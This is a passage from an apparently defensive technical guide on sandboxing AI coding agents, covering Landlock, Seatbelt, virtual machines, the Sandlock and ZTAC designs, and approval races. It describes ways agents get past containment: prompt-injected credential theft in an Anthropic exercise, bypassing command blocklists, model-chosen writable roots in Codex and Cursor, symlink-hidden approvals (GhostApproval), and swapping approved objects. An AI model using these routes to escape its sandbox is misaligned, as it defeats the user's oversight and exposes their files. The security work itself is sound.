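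Three other kinds of entry can appear in any directory:

- A device file identifies a driver in the kernel. Reading the device file for a disk returns the disk's raw contents, including files outside the workspace. Normally only the superuser can create one.
- A named pipe passes data between processes. If a tool opens one for reading in the usual way, the call waits until another process opens it for writing, which may never happen. Whatever the tool then reads comes from that process.
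- A Unix socket is an address for a local service. open() fails on a socket, so it doesn't endanger a tool that only opens files, but a program the agent starts may be able to connect to it.

A tool can deal with most of these, and with hard links, by examining the descriptor before it reads anything:

```
fd = openat2(proj, path, O_RDONLY | O_NONBLOCK, how.resolve)
s  = fstat(fd)
if s is not a regular file:  close fd and refuse
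if s.links > 1:              close fd and ask for approval
read from fd
```

O_NONBLOCK keeps the tool from waiting on a named pipe. Checking the file's type before opening it would be another TOCTOU race.

Opening some devices has an effect even if the tool never reads from them. On Linux, the flag O_PATH avoids this by returning a descriptor that identifies the object without activating the driver. After checking the object's type, the tool has to reopen the file to read it, usually through the descriptor's magic link in /proc. This works only if /proc is genuine, and the Go library *filepath-securejoin* includes defences against a fake one.

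A newer kernel interface would make both steps simpler. LKML's *[GIT PULL 08/16 for v7.2] vfs openat2* (2026), a request to merge changes into Linux 7.2, includes a flag, OPENAT2_REGULAR, that makes openat2() fail on anything except a regular file. Chowdhury, in *[PATCH v6 1/4] openat2*, gives the example of /dev/null, which produces the error EFTYPE. The request also includes a way to reopen a descriptor without /proc. Because openat2() rejects unrecognized flags, a tool can try OPENAT2_REGULAR and return to the O_PATH method if the kernel doesn't support it.

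Windows reserves some device names, such as NUL and COM1. os.Root refuses them, but a tool that builds paths itself has to check for them.

### Descriptors from the parent process

A process can also reach outside files without looking up a path. On Unix, a new program inherits its parent's open descriptors unless the parent has marked them to close when the new program starts. Suppose the harness opens .secrets as descriptor 5 to read a key, then starts a separate process for the file tools. That process can read from descriptor 5, and path rules don't apply because the file is already open. An inherited descriptor for /home/ana would be worse, since the process could use it to open anything below that directory that Ana's permissions allow.

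Go and Python mark the files they open to close automatically on exec, but C's open() doesn't unless the programmer adds the flag O_CLOEXEC. A native library inside a Python harness can therefore leave a descriptor open by mistake. A developer can check by listing /proc/self/fd on Linux or /dev/fd on macOS from within the tool process.

Closing every descriptor the process doesn't need is safer than searching for ones that might be dangerous. The launcher can place the handle on proj at number 3, after standard input, output and error, and close every descriptor from 4 upwards just before it starts the tool process. On Linux and FreeBSD, a single call to close_range() can close them all. The three standard descriptors also need checking, because one may refer to a private log file or to Ana's terminal.

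### One file with several spellings

On a volume that ignores case, .env and .ENV are the same directory entry, so the link count can't be used to detect the alias. Commey's rules ignore case for the letters A to Z, both in the broker and in the sandbox for programs. His tests compared the broker and the sandbox on 52 combinations of path and access. Every result matched the outcome he had specified, including three deliberate differences between them.

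The tool must also handle accented letters, because Unicode can represent "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a combining accent. The current Mac filesystem, APFS, treats the two spellings as the same name. If Ana's rule protects clés.txt with one spelling and the model requests the other, a byte-by-byte comparison finds no match, but the kernel still opens the file. The tool should convert both strings to the same Unicode form and then remove differences in case before comparing them.

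Ignoring case makes a deny rule stricter, which is safe on any volume, but it can make an allow rule too broad. On a typical Linux volume, docs and Docs are different directories, so a rule that allows docs/** and ignores case would also open Docs to the agent. The tool should ignore case in allow rules only where the filesystem does. On some filesystems, Linux can set case sensitivity for individual directories, so a test in the top directory may not hold for the whole tree.

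For existing files, the tool can compare device and inode numbers instead of spellings. At each request, it looks up the numbers for the protected name .env and compares them with those of the file it has opened. This catches .ENV, a different Unicode spelling and the hard link docs/settings.txt. The check works well for exact names, but a pattern such as "every file ending in .pem" would require searching the workspace. A file that doesn't exist yet has no inode to compare, so rules about creating files still depend on the spelling.

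### Preparing the workspace

Ana can remove most of these cases before the session starts:

1. Make a fresh copy of the project in an empty directory. Use `git clone --no-hardlinks` for a local repository. A copying program that preserves hard links would also copy the alias for .env, so turn that option off. Leave out files the agent doesn't need, especially .env. Ana will have to merge the agent's changes back into her own copy.
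2. Put the copy on its own filesystem, such as a disk image or a separate volume. Hard links can't cross filesystems, so none can lead to her other files, and every name of a multiply linked file is in the workspace. A bind mount from her home filesystem doesn't guarantee this, because a program outside it can still link her files into the original directory.
3. Mount the filesystem with the option nodev, which makes the kernel refuse to open device files there. The option doesn't affect named pipes or sockets.
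4. Mount nothing else below the workspace, including /proc, and use RESOLVE_NO_XDEV where it is available. Grant any extra directory through its own handle.
5. Find out whether the volume ignores case or Unicode spelling, and set the rules to match. A case-sensitive volume removes the case aliases, though some Mac programs don't work on one.
6. Start the tool process with only the three standard descriptors and its directory handles.
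7. Search the finished workspace for anything that slipped through. Both commands should print nothing:

```
find proj -xdev -type f -links +1                  # several names
find proj -xdev ! -type f ! -type d ! -type l      # special files
```

8. Keep checking the type and link count of every file the tools open, because programs that the agent runs can create new hard links and named pipes during the session.

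## Confining the programs that tools start

A coding agent has to run tests, compile code and use git, so most harnesses give it a shell tool. That one tool can undo everything the file tools achieve. Suppose Ana's file tool keeps every lookup inside proj and checks every file it opens, and the model then makes these calls:

```
read_file("../.secrets")            the file tool refuses
run_command("cat ../.secrets")      cat opens the file and prints it
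run_command("python3 report.py")    the script can open any file Ana can
```

The new processes run under Ana's user ID and can pass any path to open(), so the file tool's handle on proj doesn't restrict them. Once an agent has a shell or an interpreter, the containment property has to cover every system call made by every program the agent starts, directly or indirectly.

The harness alone can't confine the programs that tools start. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, advice from the company's security testers, explains that an application can inspect a tool call before running it but cannot monitor or control the resulting subprocess. The operating system can restrict that subprocess while it runs.

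### Why filtering commands doesn't confine them

Many harnesses check each command against a list of forbidden or allowed commands. A list that forbids reading .env is easy to bypass because the shell expands variables and wildcards before the program receives its arguments, so a command can refer to .env without containing that name. Lists of forbidden commands also have to anticipate every program that can read a file. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a test of 1,709 such lists collected from GitHub. The testing tool, ShellSieve, used a language model to propose ways around each list and ran them in a sandbox. Depending on the kind of bypass, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists were fragile.

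A list of allowed commands is stricter, but a program's name doesn't determine what it will do. Such a list would naturally include git's subcommands for displaying history, but some of their options write output to a file or read files outside the repository. In one incident Commey describes, an allowed display command overwrote the repository's settings, and the next routine git command ran a program named in the new settings. A filter that looks for dangerous options must also recognise abbreviations, because git accepts any unambiguous beginning of a long option. Even a git command with no options can start other programs if the repository's settings specify them.

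Filtering arguments cannot confine an interpreter. The command `python3 report.py` looks the same whatever the script contains, and the agent can write the script with a file tool that is working as intended. Build tools and test runners have the same problem because they execute code from the project. If Ana allows only the command that runs her tests, the agent can still run any code it can put in a test.

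*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a paper on a Linux sandbox for agents, treats a command's arguments as a useful signal but not as a security boundary, because hostile code can rename a forbidden tool or reimplement it. For example, when a test runner starts, package installation has finished, so the harness can withdraw network access. Filtering arguments also catches careless commands, but the operating system has to enforce the limit on file access.

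### Landlock

Landlock is a Linux feature that lets an ordinary process give up access to files, for itself and for every program it later starts. It doesn't require an administrator's privileges. Once the restrictions apply, the process can add more but cannot remove any. In outline, a launcher for Ana's agent would do this:

```
rules = new ruleset covering read, write, create, delete, execute, ...
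add to rules:  handle on /usr   ->  read, execute
add to rules:  handle on proj   ->  read, write, create, delete
set no_new_privs                 # no extra privilege from setuid programs
apply rules to this process
start the command
```

The first line lists the kinds of access that Landlock will refuse unless a rule allows them. Landlock leaves any other kind unrestricted, so a launcher that omits deletion from the list does not prevent it. Each rule attaches permissions to an open handle, so it still applies to the same directory if Ana renames proj.

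The command itself doesn't need handles. When it opens an ordinary path, the kernel resolves the path as usual, then looks for rules on the object it found and on the directories above it:

| File the command asks for | Where the kernel finds a rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| proj/docs/notes.txt | on proj | opens |
| /home/ana/.secrets | nowhere | refuses |
| proj/docs/latest, the symlink to .secrets | nowhere, because it checks .secrets | refuses |
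| proj/.env | on proj | opens |

The kernel checks the object it has already found, so a command can't get around the restrictions by swapping a directory for a symlink. Landlock also blocks linking or moving a file into a directory where the process would have more access to it, so a command can't hard-link .secrets into docs. If someone made that hard link earlier, though, a command can still reach the file through it.

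The last row of the table shows Landlock's main limitation for this purpose. Rules can only add permissions, so no rule can exclude .env from a tree that another rule allows. A process can stack up to 16 rulesets, all of which must allow an access, but the rules within each ruleset still only add permissions. The launcher could instead grant access individually to docs and every other entry of proj except .env, but the agent could not then create new files at the top level of the project.

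The kernel documentation *Landlock* (Salaün, October 2026) lists operations that Landlock cannot yet restrict. They include reading a file's metadata with stat(), testing access to it, locking it, and changing its permission bits, owner, timestamps or extended attributes. A confined command can't open .secrets, but because it runs as Ana, it can still make the file readable by every account on the machine. That violates the goal of no writes outside the workspace, so a launcher that uses Landlock needs another way to block these changes.

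Files that the process opened before applying the rules are also exempt, which is another reason for the launcher to close inherited descriptors. Landlock covers less on older kernels. Blocking connections to Unix sockets with a path requires version 9 of its interface, and applying rules to all threads of a running process requires version 8. Before version 8, a harness that confined itself from one thread left its other existing threads unrestricted.

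Salaün recommends that programs use whatever protection the running kernel offers, and the sample code continues if Landlock is missing. This is reasonable when developers want some protection against bugs in their own programs. But an agent's launcher should stop if a restriction it relies on is unavailable, because Ana will assume the confinement is active.

### Mount namespaces and seccomp

Linux can also give a process its own arrangement of mounted directories, called a mount namespace. Bubblewrap, a common launcher for such sandboxes, could construct this view for Ana's agent:

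```
/usr                      read-only
/home/ana/proj            writable
/home/ana/proj/.git       read-only
/home/ana/proj/.env       an empty file mounted over the real one
/tmp                      a new, empty filesystem
```

Inside this view, /home/ana/.secrets doesn't exist. Unlike Landlock, the view can hide one file in an allowed directory, and a read-only mount also blocks changes to permission bits and timestamps. But each mount covers only one name, so the passwords remain available through the hard link docs/settings.txt. A mount also can't protect a name that doesn't exist at launch, because there is nothing to mount over. Zed's *Sandboxing*, documentation for a code editor with a built-in agent, warns that a command with access to a directory that isn't a git repository can create a .git directory there.

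The launcher must also mount the object that Ana approved, even if another program changes the path in the meantime. On Linux, Zed ensures this by holding an open descriptor for the object. This isn't guaranteed to work for Windows files that Linux programs reach through WSL, the Windows feature for running Linux, though Zed's developers could not exploit the gap when they tested it.

Sandboxes usually combine the namespace with seccomp, a kernel filter that accepts or refuses system calls based on their number and simple arguments. The filter receives a path argument only as a memory address and can't read the text stored there, so it can't distinguish notes.txt from .secrets. It can protect the restrictions on file access by refusing whole classes of calls, such as those that mount filesystems or control other processes. It could also block every change to permission bits, which would close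 that gap in Landlock but break builds that make their own scripts executable.

Both mechanisms depend on the kernel having no exploitable bugs. Bubblewrap's unprivileged mode also uses user namespaces, which attackers have used often enough that Ubuntu has restricted them since version 23.10. An older variant of bubblewrap avoids user namespaces by running as the superuser. Zed refuses to use that variant because the model can influence the launcher's arguments.

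### Seatbelt, Capsicum and virtual machines

Seatbelt, the sandbox in macOS, takes a profile made up of allow and deny clauses. The clauses can contain path patterns, and the last clause that matches decides:

```
deny everything
allow reading and writing below proj
deny reading and writing any file named .env
```

This can exclude one file from an allowed directory tree, as well as files that don't exist yet. The kernel compares the patterns with the resolved path, so an attacker can't get around them with a symlink to .env, but can with a hard link. File rules aren't enough on their own, because some macOS services can start programs outside the sandbox on request. Zed therefore lets commands contact only a list of services that development tools need. Apple has deprecated the command that applies these profiles, but Commey notes that deployed agent sandboxes still rely on it.

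Capsicum's capability mode, described earlier for small file-tool processes, grants all access through handles, so it doesn't suit most compilers and interpreters that an agent runs.

A virtual machine goes further than any of these by running the agent's commands on a separate kernel, called the guest. The host shares a chosen folder with the guest, which cannot name any other host files. Even a command that gains superuser privileges inside the guest can reach only the shared folder on the host. However, a service on the host has to open the shared files, often with Ana's authority, so it is another deputy that must handle paths correctly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that symlinks can defeat a careless path check here too.

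| Mechanism | How it grants access | Can it exclude .env but allow the rest of proj? | What it trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock | By handle, for the tree below it | No | Host kernel, launcher |
| Mount namespace with seccomp | By mounting chosen directories | Yes, for names that exist at launch | Host kernel, launcher |
| Seatbelt | By path pattern, at each access | Yes, including files created later | Host kernel and system services, author of the profile |
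| Capsicum | By handle | No | FreeBSD kernel, process that supplies the handles |
| Virtual machine | By shared folder | Only if the file is left out of the folder | Hypervisor, file-sharing service |

All five can fail through a service outside the sandbox. For example, a container daemon runs with high privileges and will mount almost any directory for a program that can connect to its socket. Commey lists a disclosed escape of this kind that affected Codex CLI, Cursor and Gemini CLI.

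### What vendors deploy

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced two features of Claude Code built on sandboxing. According to the company's later account, the sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands may read files, write only in the workspace, and have no network access by default. The change reduced permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic, because commands that stay within these limits no longer need the user's approval.

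Zed uses the same two mechanisms with similar defaults. Its commands can read most of the filesystem and write inside open projects, but they can't change git's metadata, even if the user approves wider write access. They also can't open Unix sockets, which stops them from escaping the sandbox through a container daemon's socket. OpenAI's Codex also uses Seatbelt on macOS, according to Commey.

With broad read access, any command can read /home/ana/.secrets and print it, and the harness then passes the output to the model. The network restriction stops the command from sending the file elsewhere, but it doesn't achieve Ana's goal of no reads outside the workspace. NVIDIA's guidance similarly makes blocking outside writes mandatory but only recommends blocking outside reads. Broad read access saves the vendor from listing every library and settings file that a development tool might need.

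An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 suggests that this convenience is risky. A researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code that included a request to send out the employee's cloud credentials. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not detect it. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped it, through network controls and filesystem boundaries that keep the credentials out of reach. A sandbox with unrestricted reads provides the network controls but leaves the credentials readable.

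These products also confine commands rather than the whole agent. Zed's sandbox covers its terminal and its tool for fetching web pages, but not the agent's other tools, the language servers or the editor itself. The built-in file tools therefore still need safe path handling. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected prompt or a careless approval can make that process run a command unsandboxed. Zed can also ask the user to approve an unsandboxed command. If bubblewrap doesn't work on a Linux machine, Zed may run commands unsandboxed and show a warning.

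Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork because the product is aimed at office workers, whom it didn't expect to judge shell commands. The machine mounts Claude's settings folder and a workspace folder that the user selects. The user can make a folder read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. Credentials stay in the host's keychain.

In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no process outside could grant an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic later moved the agent loop, the part that exchanges messages with the model and calls tools, to the host and left code execution in the guest. Anthropic says this had little effect on security because the virtual machine still confines the code the agent runs. That is true if the adversary controls only the model. If the adversary compromises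 the agent loop, the virtual machine no longer contains it, because the loop now runs on the host. Local Model Context Protocol servers also moved to the host, where they have the same access as other installed software.

### Sandlock

Sandlock, a Linux sandbox written in Rust, combines Landlock and seccomp with a supervisor process that runs outside the sandbox. Rules such as "write only below proj" are fixed before the command starts, so Landlock enforces them in the kernel. A seccomp filter refuses some system calls outright and sends a few others to the supervisor, which makes the decisions that depend on what a program does. The kernel keeps the calling thread waiting while the supervisor decides.

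This arrangement can reintroduce the TOCTOU race. Suppose a program asks to connect to a permitted server, and the supervisor reads the address from the program's memory and approves it. If the supervisor then lets the original call continue, the kernel reads the address again, and another thread may have changed it in between. To avoid this, Sandlock copies the address once, checks the copy, and connects on the program's behalf using that copy, instead of letting the original call continue.

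The supervisor can't start a program on the caller's behalf, so when a rule needs to inspect the arguments, Sandlock first freezes every thread and process that could change them. If it can't freeze them all, it refuses the call. It leaves decisions about paths to Landlock and doesn't inspect path strings itself. Sandlock's policies can list denied paths, but Landlock can't refuse a file inside a tree it allows, so anyone who wants such a rule to protect .env should test it.

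The supervisor can also redirect a command's writes to a separate directory. The command then reads its own changes merged with the original files, while the files in proj stay unchanged. When the command finishes, the harness can apply the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. Ana could use this to review a build script's changes before they reach her project.

Another feature divides a task into stages, each with its own restrictions, and connects them with pipes. A stage without network access might read a private file and pass a summary to a stage that has network access but can't open the file. The kernel enforces the separation, but it doesn't check what goes through the pipe, so the first stage could put the private data in its summary.

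On the designers' workstation, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run a trivial program. All ten of the designers' checks on files, network access and resource limits gave the expected result. These fixed checks show that the rules work as configured, but they are weak evidence that the rules would stop an attacker who searches for a way around them.

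Wang and Zheng trust the host kernel, the supervisor and the agent runtime that embeds Sandlock. The runtime can use Landlock to drop some of its own access after it starts, but it can't place itself under the supervisor, which has to be a separate parent process. Sandlock requires Linux 6.12 or later and won't run with an older version of Landlock instead of silently offering less protection. Its designers still recommend a small virtual machine for hostile programs from several customers on one machine.

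### ZTAC's broker

A command sandbox leaves the harness itself with all of Ana's authority. ZTAC removes that authority. Its Seatbelt profile lets the agent process load system libraries, read its own signing key, run its own program and connect to one Unix socket. The process can't start other programs, open network connections or read the contents of the workspace. The socket connects it to the broker, which runs outside the sandbox.

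Commey chose not to let the agent read the workspace directly, although that would be faster, because the policy has to control reads of sensitive files. The agent's requests to its model also go through the broker, as requests to a permitted network address.

The broker handles each request in six stages. Suppose the agent asks it to run a Python test script:

1. **Authenticate.** The request names the tool and its parameters, and includes a stated purpose, a timestamp and a random number for one-time use. The agent signs all of this with its key. The broker checks the signature, rejects requests that are old or repeated, and confirms that this agent may use the tool. It needs the signature because any process running as Ana can connect to the socket.
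2. **Resolve.** The broker turns names into the things it will act on. It replaces "python3" with the full path of a program that it selected at start-up, and resolves the working directory to a place in the workspace. For a file request, it finds the path and inode.
3. **Decide.** The policy allows the resolved operation, requires approval or denies it. It allows interpreters only if the sandbox for started programs is active. The agent's stated purpose has no influence on the decision.
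4. **Gate.** If the operation needs approval, the broker stores the request and returns an identifier. The agent can submit the request again after a person has decided.
5. **Execute.** For a file, the broker uses the directory-handle walk described earlier. For a program, it generates a new Seatbelt profile, clears the environment variables, which might contain keys, and starts the program under that profile.
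6. **Record.** The broker adds the outcome to a signed log. It has already written an authorisation record before the execution stage, and if that write failed, it runs nothing.

The first and third stages would be of little use without the fifth, because an agent that is not allowed to read .env through the broker could write a script to read it instead. If the broker and the sandbox had separate lists of rules, the agent could use whichever was weaker. ZTAC therefore generates the sandbox rules from the broker's policy.

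The two systems apply rules in opposite orders. In the broker, the first matching rule decides, while in Seatbelt the last one does, so the translation reverses the list. In simplified form, a policy that protects password files but allows a sample file becomes:

```
broker, first match decides          Seatbelt, last match decides

.env.example    allow                allow  everything in the workspace
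.env*           ask for approval     deny   .env*
anything else   allow                allow  .env.example
```

The broker's "ask for approval" becomes "deny" in the generated profile because a running program cannot wait for a reviewer. The profile is also stricter about directories. It forbids programs to create, rename or remove the directories named in restricting rules. A script could otherwise write a file in an ordinary directory and then rename that directory to a protected name, because a restricting rule matches only paths below the protected name.

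An early version of ZTAC copied a file name into the sandbox profile without escaping it. Because the agent controls the file name, it could choose one that became part of the rules and widened the sandbox. Commey fixed this by escaping every path before adding it to the profile. Any design that builds sandbox rules from text needs the same precaution.

Git is an example of why ZTAC filters arguments as well as sandboxing programs. The broker requires the first argument to be a permitted subcommand, which rules out the global options that normally come before it. It rejects 14 other options and their abbreviations. It also sets which repository git uses and overrides 14 of the settings through which a repository could start other programs.

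Confining git takes both these checks and the sandbox. Git has to write its own metadata to do its job, and the kernel can't distinguish that work from an overwrite of git's settings file triggered by an option. The checks don't cover filter programs, because a repository can define them under any name, which leaves the broker no fixed setting to override. The sandbox stops those programs by letting git execute only files from its own toolchain.

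ZTAC runs only on macOS. On Linux, Landlock could confine the agent process, but it couldn't express the policy's exceptions for the programs that the broker starts. Commey suggests giving those programs a view of the workspace that omits the protected files, or using a supervisor like Sandlock's. Nobody has built a Linux version of ZTAC with either approach.

### Choosing a sandbox, a virtual machine or a broker

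A plain sandbox keeps ordinary tools working. Wang and Zheng ran Python, make, Node.js and pytest unmodified in Sandlock after granting access to the temporary directories those programs needed. ZTAC bans creating processes, which breaks builds that start subprocesses, and it adds a few milliseconds to every request. A sandbox can also wrap an existing agent's commands, whereas ZTAC requires a developer to replace the agent's tools with calls to the broker. Commey tested ZTAC with scripted requests rather than a real agent.

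Anthropic's experience is another argument for the simpler designs. Its developers found widely used components such as the hypervisor and seccomp dependable, but the network proxy they wrote themselves had failed. A broker is also new, specialised code. ZTAC's trusted part has 3,164 lines, not counting libraries, and a mistake in it can affect every file it can open.

Virtual machines take longer to start, and security software on the host can't monitor what happens inside them, which troubled some of Anthropic's business customers. They also protect a single file inside the shared folder no better than a sandbox does.

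Ana's decision mostly depends on whether she can keep sensitive files out of the workspace. If the agent can work on the prepared copy of proj described earlier, which leaves out .env, she doesn't need different rules for different files. A virtual machine containing the whole agent, with only that copy shared, would then limit reads and writes without a broker. NVIDIA likewise recommends confining the entire development environment, including everything it starts, and running it under a separate user account where possible. With a separate account, the kernel's ordinary permission checks can distinguish the agent from Ana, though they still don't protect files that every account may read.

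A broker is worthwhile when the agent may use some of the files around it only in certain circumstances. Ana might want the agent to read .env only after she approves the request, or to make a commit without being able to rewrite git's settings. A shared folder can't express these rules, because they require checking each operation before it happens. She could still put the agent's process in a virtual machine and leave the broker on the host, so that a bug in the guest's kernel would not give the agent access to her files.

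## Granting, approving and revoking access

Every mechanism described so far enforces a boundary that somebody has already chosen, such as a handle on proj, a shared folder or a broker's policy. If Ana or her harness chooses badly, even a correct file tool confines the agent to the wrong place. She also has to choose more than once, because an agent may need another file halfway through its work and no longer need it an hour later.

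### The agent must not choose its own boundary

A program that can set its own limits isn't confined. Harnesses tend to let the model set its own limits by accident, when they use one value for two purposes. The model can reasonably choose the directory a command starts in, since some tests run only from a particular subdirectory. The sandbox needs a root directory below which commands may write. If the harness uses the starting directory as the root, the model also chooses where its commands may write.

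NVD's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail* reports that Codex CLI versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could treat a working directory generated by the model as the sandbox's writable root, even if it was outside the folder where the user had started the session. Version 0.39.0 fixed this by basing the boundary on the folder where the session started. Cursor had much the same flaw until version 3.0. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-50548 Detail*, its sandbox let each command write to its working directory, and the agent could set that directory in the tool call. GitHub rated the Cursor flaw critical. An agent that can write anywhere Ana can will usually find a way to run code outside the sandbox too.

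In both products, the sandbox enforced the boundary it received. A tester who compared each write with that boundary would have found nothing wrong, so the comparison has to use the directory the user chose. A safer harness keeps the two values apart:

```
at the start:      root  = handle on the directory Ana chose
for each command:  start = the model's directory, resolved beneath root
                   if that fails: refuse
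                   run the command in start, with writes limited to root
```

Ana can also grant more access than she meant to. Many tools use the directory they are started in as the workspace, so if she starts the agent in /home/ana, the workspace includes .secrets. The same can happen when a harness searches upwards for a .git directory to find the top of the project. If Ana keeps her settings files in a repository at /home/ana and starts the agent in /home/ana/tax, which has no repository of its own, the search ends at her home directory. The harness should display the root it will use, and ask for confirmation if that is a home directory or "/".

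Narrowing the boundary is harmless, so an agent that starts a subagent (a second agent for part of the task) can give it a handle on docs instead of proj. The agent must not be able to give the subagent anything the agent doesn't hold itself.

### Choosing a file as a way of granting it

Suppose the agent needs last year's figures, which are somewhere in /home/ana/tax. In the usual design, the model supplies a path and the harness asks Ana to allow or deny it. She has to work out what the path refers to, and the harness has to make sure that it later opens the same thing. Object-capability systems have a different pattern for this, called a powerbox:

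1. The file tool asks for a file and may give a reason, but it doesn't supply a path.
2. A trusted process with Ana's authority opens a file dialog. The agent can't see or control the dialog.
3. Ana selects figures.csv.
4. The trusted process opens that file and passes the descriptor to the file tool.

When Ana selects a file, she both identifies it and authorizes the tool to use it, so she doesn't need a separate permission prompt. If she cancels, the tool receives only a notice that she cancelled. An ordinary desktop program's file dialog looks the same but grants no new access, because the program could already open every file she can. Web browsers come closer to a powerbox, because a web page can't read her disk but does receive the file she picks for an upload.

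A powerbox can work without a window. The shell's handling of "cat < foo.txt", described earlier, would be a complete powerbox if cat had no other access. A launcher can handle a directory named on its command line the same way. Claude Cowork's folder selection also resembles a powerbox.

A powerbox depends on Ana choosing the file herself. If the dialog opens with the model's suggestion already selected, she is again approving a name the model chose. The model's output can also persuade her to select the wrong file. If she selects a symlink, the dialog should show its target before she confirms. The main practical limit is the number of files, since an agent may open hundreds. It may also work overnight, when nobody can answer a dialog. Ana will therefore normally select a directory at the start and use the powerbox for exceptions.

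### Permission manifests

A manifest declares in advance what a program may use. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to MCP servers, which commonly run as subprocesses of the agent with all of its privileges. Each server gets a manifest, modelled on Android app permissions, that lists the resources it may use, such as files, networks or secrets. A separate enforcement engine runs the server, without requiring changes to its code, and blocks access to anything the manifest doesn't list.

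Bühler and colleagues collected the 296 most popular MCP servers and generated manifests automatically from their source code. They sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers for review. Of the manifests whose developers replied, 80.9% were correct without changes, and the vocabulary covered every permission those servers needed. The engine blocked most of the threats in several malicious servers and added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that it can't prevent misuse of the permissions that a manifest grants.

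The accuracy figure measures how well a manifest describes the server, not whether Ana should accept it. If a server's code reads private keys, an accurate manifest will include that access. Someone other than the developer still has to decide whether the request is reasonable, because otherwise the confined party is again setting its own boundary.

| | Permission manifest | Powerbox |
|---|---|---|
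| Who specifies the access | The developer, or a program that analyses the code | The user |
| When | Before the server runs | When the tool needs the file |
| What the tool receives | Nothing it can use directly | A handle on the selected object |
| What later decides an access | An engine that compares it with the manifest | The handle itself |

A manifest string is not tied to a particular object, as a handle is, so if another program replaces the docs directory, a string that names docs applies to the new one. Passing the string from one tool to another also grants no access, so the engine needs a further rule for delegation. A harness can pass on a handle and can later revoke access through that handle without changing what other tools may do.

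Ana can read a manifest before installing the server and compare two versions of it. The manifest also survives a restart, which closes every open descriptor. Manifests suit files that a program always needs, such as its libraries and cache, while a powerbox is for documents she chooses for one task.

### An approval is a check with a long gap before use

When a harness asks Ana to approve an operation, she checks it, and the harness acts on her answer later. The filesystem race described earlier can recur between those two steps. Ana may answer in ten seconds or after lunch, and the agent or its programs may keep working in the meantime.

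The same kind of gap exists between an agent's tool calls even when no person is involved. An agent may read some state, such as a calendar, in one call and act on it in a later call as though nothing had changed. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) made an early attempt to measure this problem in *Mind the Gap*. They took 66 tasks with at least two tool calls from an existing test suite that covered banking, Slack, travel and office work. Judging by hand from the correct sequence of calls, they found that 56 of the 66 could go wrong if something changed the state between calls, though this counts opportunities for a race rather than successful attacks.

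The most effective defence was to fuse two dependent calls into one tool, so the model didn't have to interpret the first result before the second call began. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average window between the calls from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds. Rewriting the user's prompt helped much less, reducing the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. An automatic monitor detected only 25% of the vulnerable sequences, or 14% when the agent had made the plan itself. These results come from GPT-4o, an old model, but the window between calls doesn't depend on the model's ability.

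Fusing calls, like Dean and Hu's repeated checks, makes the race harder to win but doesn't remove it. Speed can't protect an approval at all. ZTAC's approvals last ten minutes, about 350 times as long as the original 1.70-second window. Work on coding agents in 2026 has therefore concentrated on whether the approved action is still the one that runs.

### GhostApproval

An approval can fail before the gap begins if the dialog doesn't identify what Ana is approving. *GhostApproval*, a July 2026 report by the security company Wiz, described six coding assistants that followed a symlink in a malicious repository and wrote to a file outside the workspace. Three asked first, but their dialogs showed the link's name instead of its target. The others wrote before the user could refuse, or without asking.

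| Assistant | What the user saw | Response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A prompt naming the link | Rejected the report; current versions warn |
| Cursor | A proposed edit naming the link | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt naming the link | Fixed |
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button after the write | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons after the write | Acknowledged, no fix yet |
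| Augment | No prompt | Acknowledged, no fix yet |

In the Claude Code test, the model's reasoning identified the target as a sensitive configuration file, but the harness built the prompt it showed the user from the path in the tool call. Because users may not see what is in the model's reasoning, a harness has to resolve the path itself and display the result.

Anthropic replied that the case "falls outside our current threat model", because the user had confirmed that she trusted the directory at the start of the session and had then approved the edit. This position has some merit, since a harness can't protect somebody who approves everything, and opening a hostile repository carries other dangers too. But Ana confirms her trust before the agent has examined the directory, and probably before she has. Her approval of the edit covers only what the prompt showed her, so if the prompt named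 a project file, she made no decision about a file in her home directory.

It is unclear when Claude Code began warning about symlinks. Anthropic later told Wiz that a warning had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz submitted its report. Wiz nevertheless lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, and says that versions from 2.1.173 resolve symlinks and warn before writing to sensitive files. Neither company explains the discrepancy.

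The Hacker News found no sign that anyone had used GhostApproval in a real attack. It also reports that another security company, Adversa AI, had published the same pattern in May, again in six agents, including GitHub Copilot and Grok Build. The two findings suggest a common design error: the harness requests approval for the path it was given, then lets an ordinary file operation follow the link.

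Wiz recommends resolving symlinks before the prompt appears, warning the user if the target is outside the workspace, and writing nothing until they agree. With these changes Ana would know which file she was approving, but somebody could still change the link after she read the prompt.

### What ZTAC binds an approval to

Commey found this second problem in his own broker. An early version of ZTAC displayed the resolved file but tied the approval only to the request's parameters. The agent asked to read a symlink that led to a test certificate, and the reviewer approved the certificate. A script then pointed the link at .env. When the agent presented the approval, the parameters still matched, so the broker accepted it.

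The other flaw concerned git commits. Git builds a commit from the index, a list of the changes selected for it. The reviewer approved a commit containing a typo fix. The agent then added a second change to the index, which the policy let it do without review, and used the approval. The request was identical to the approved one, but the commit now included code that nobody had reviewed.

In the finished version, each approval covers a combination of facts:

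```
requester     the agent that asked
request       the tool and its exact parameters
object        the resolved file, or the fact that no file exists yet
for git       the current commit and branch, stored references, the index
limits        usable once, within ten minutes
```

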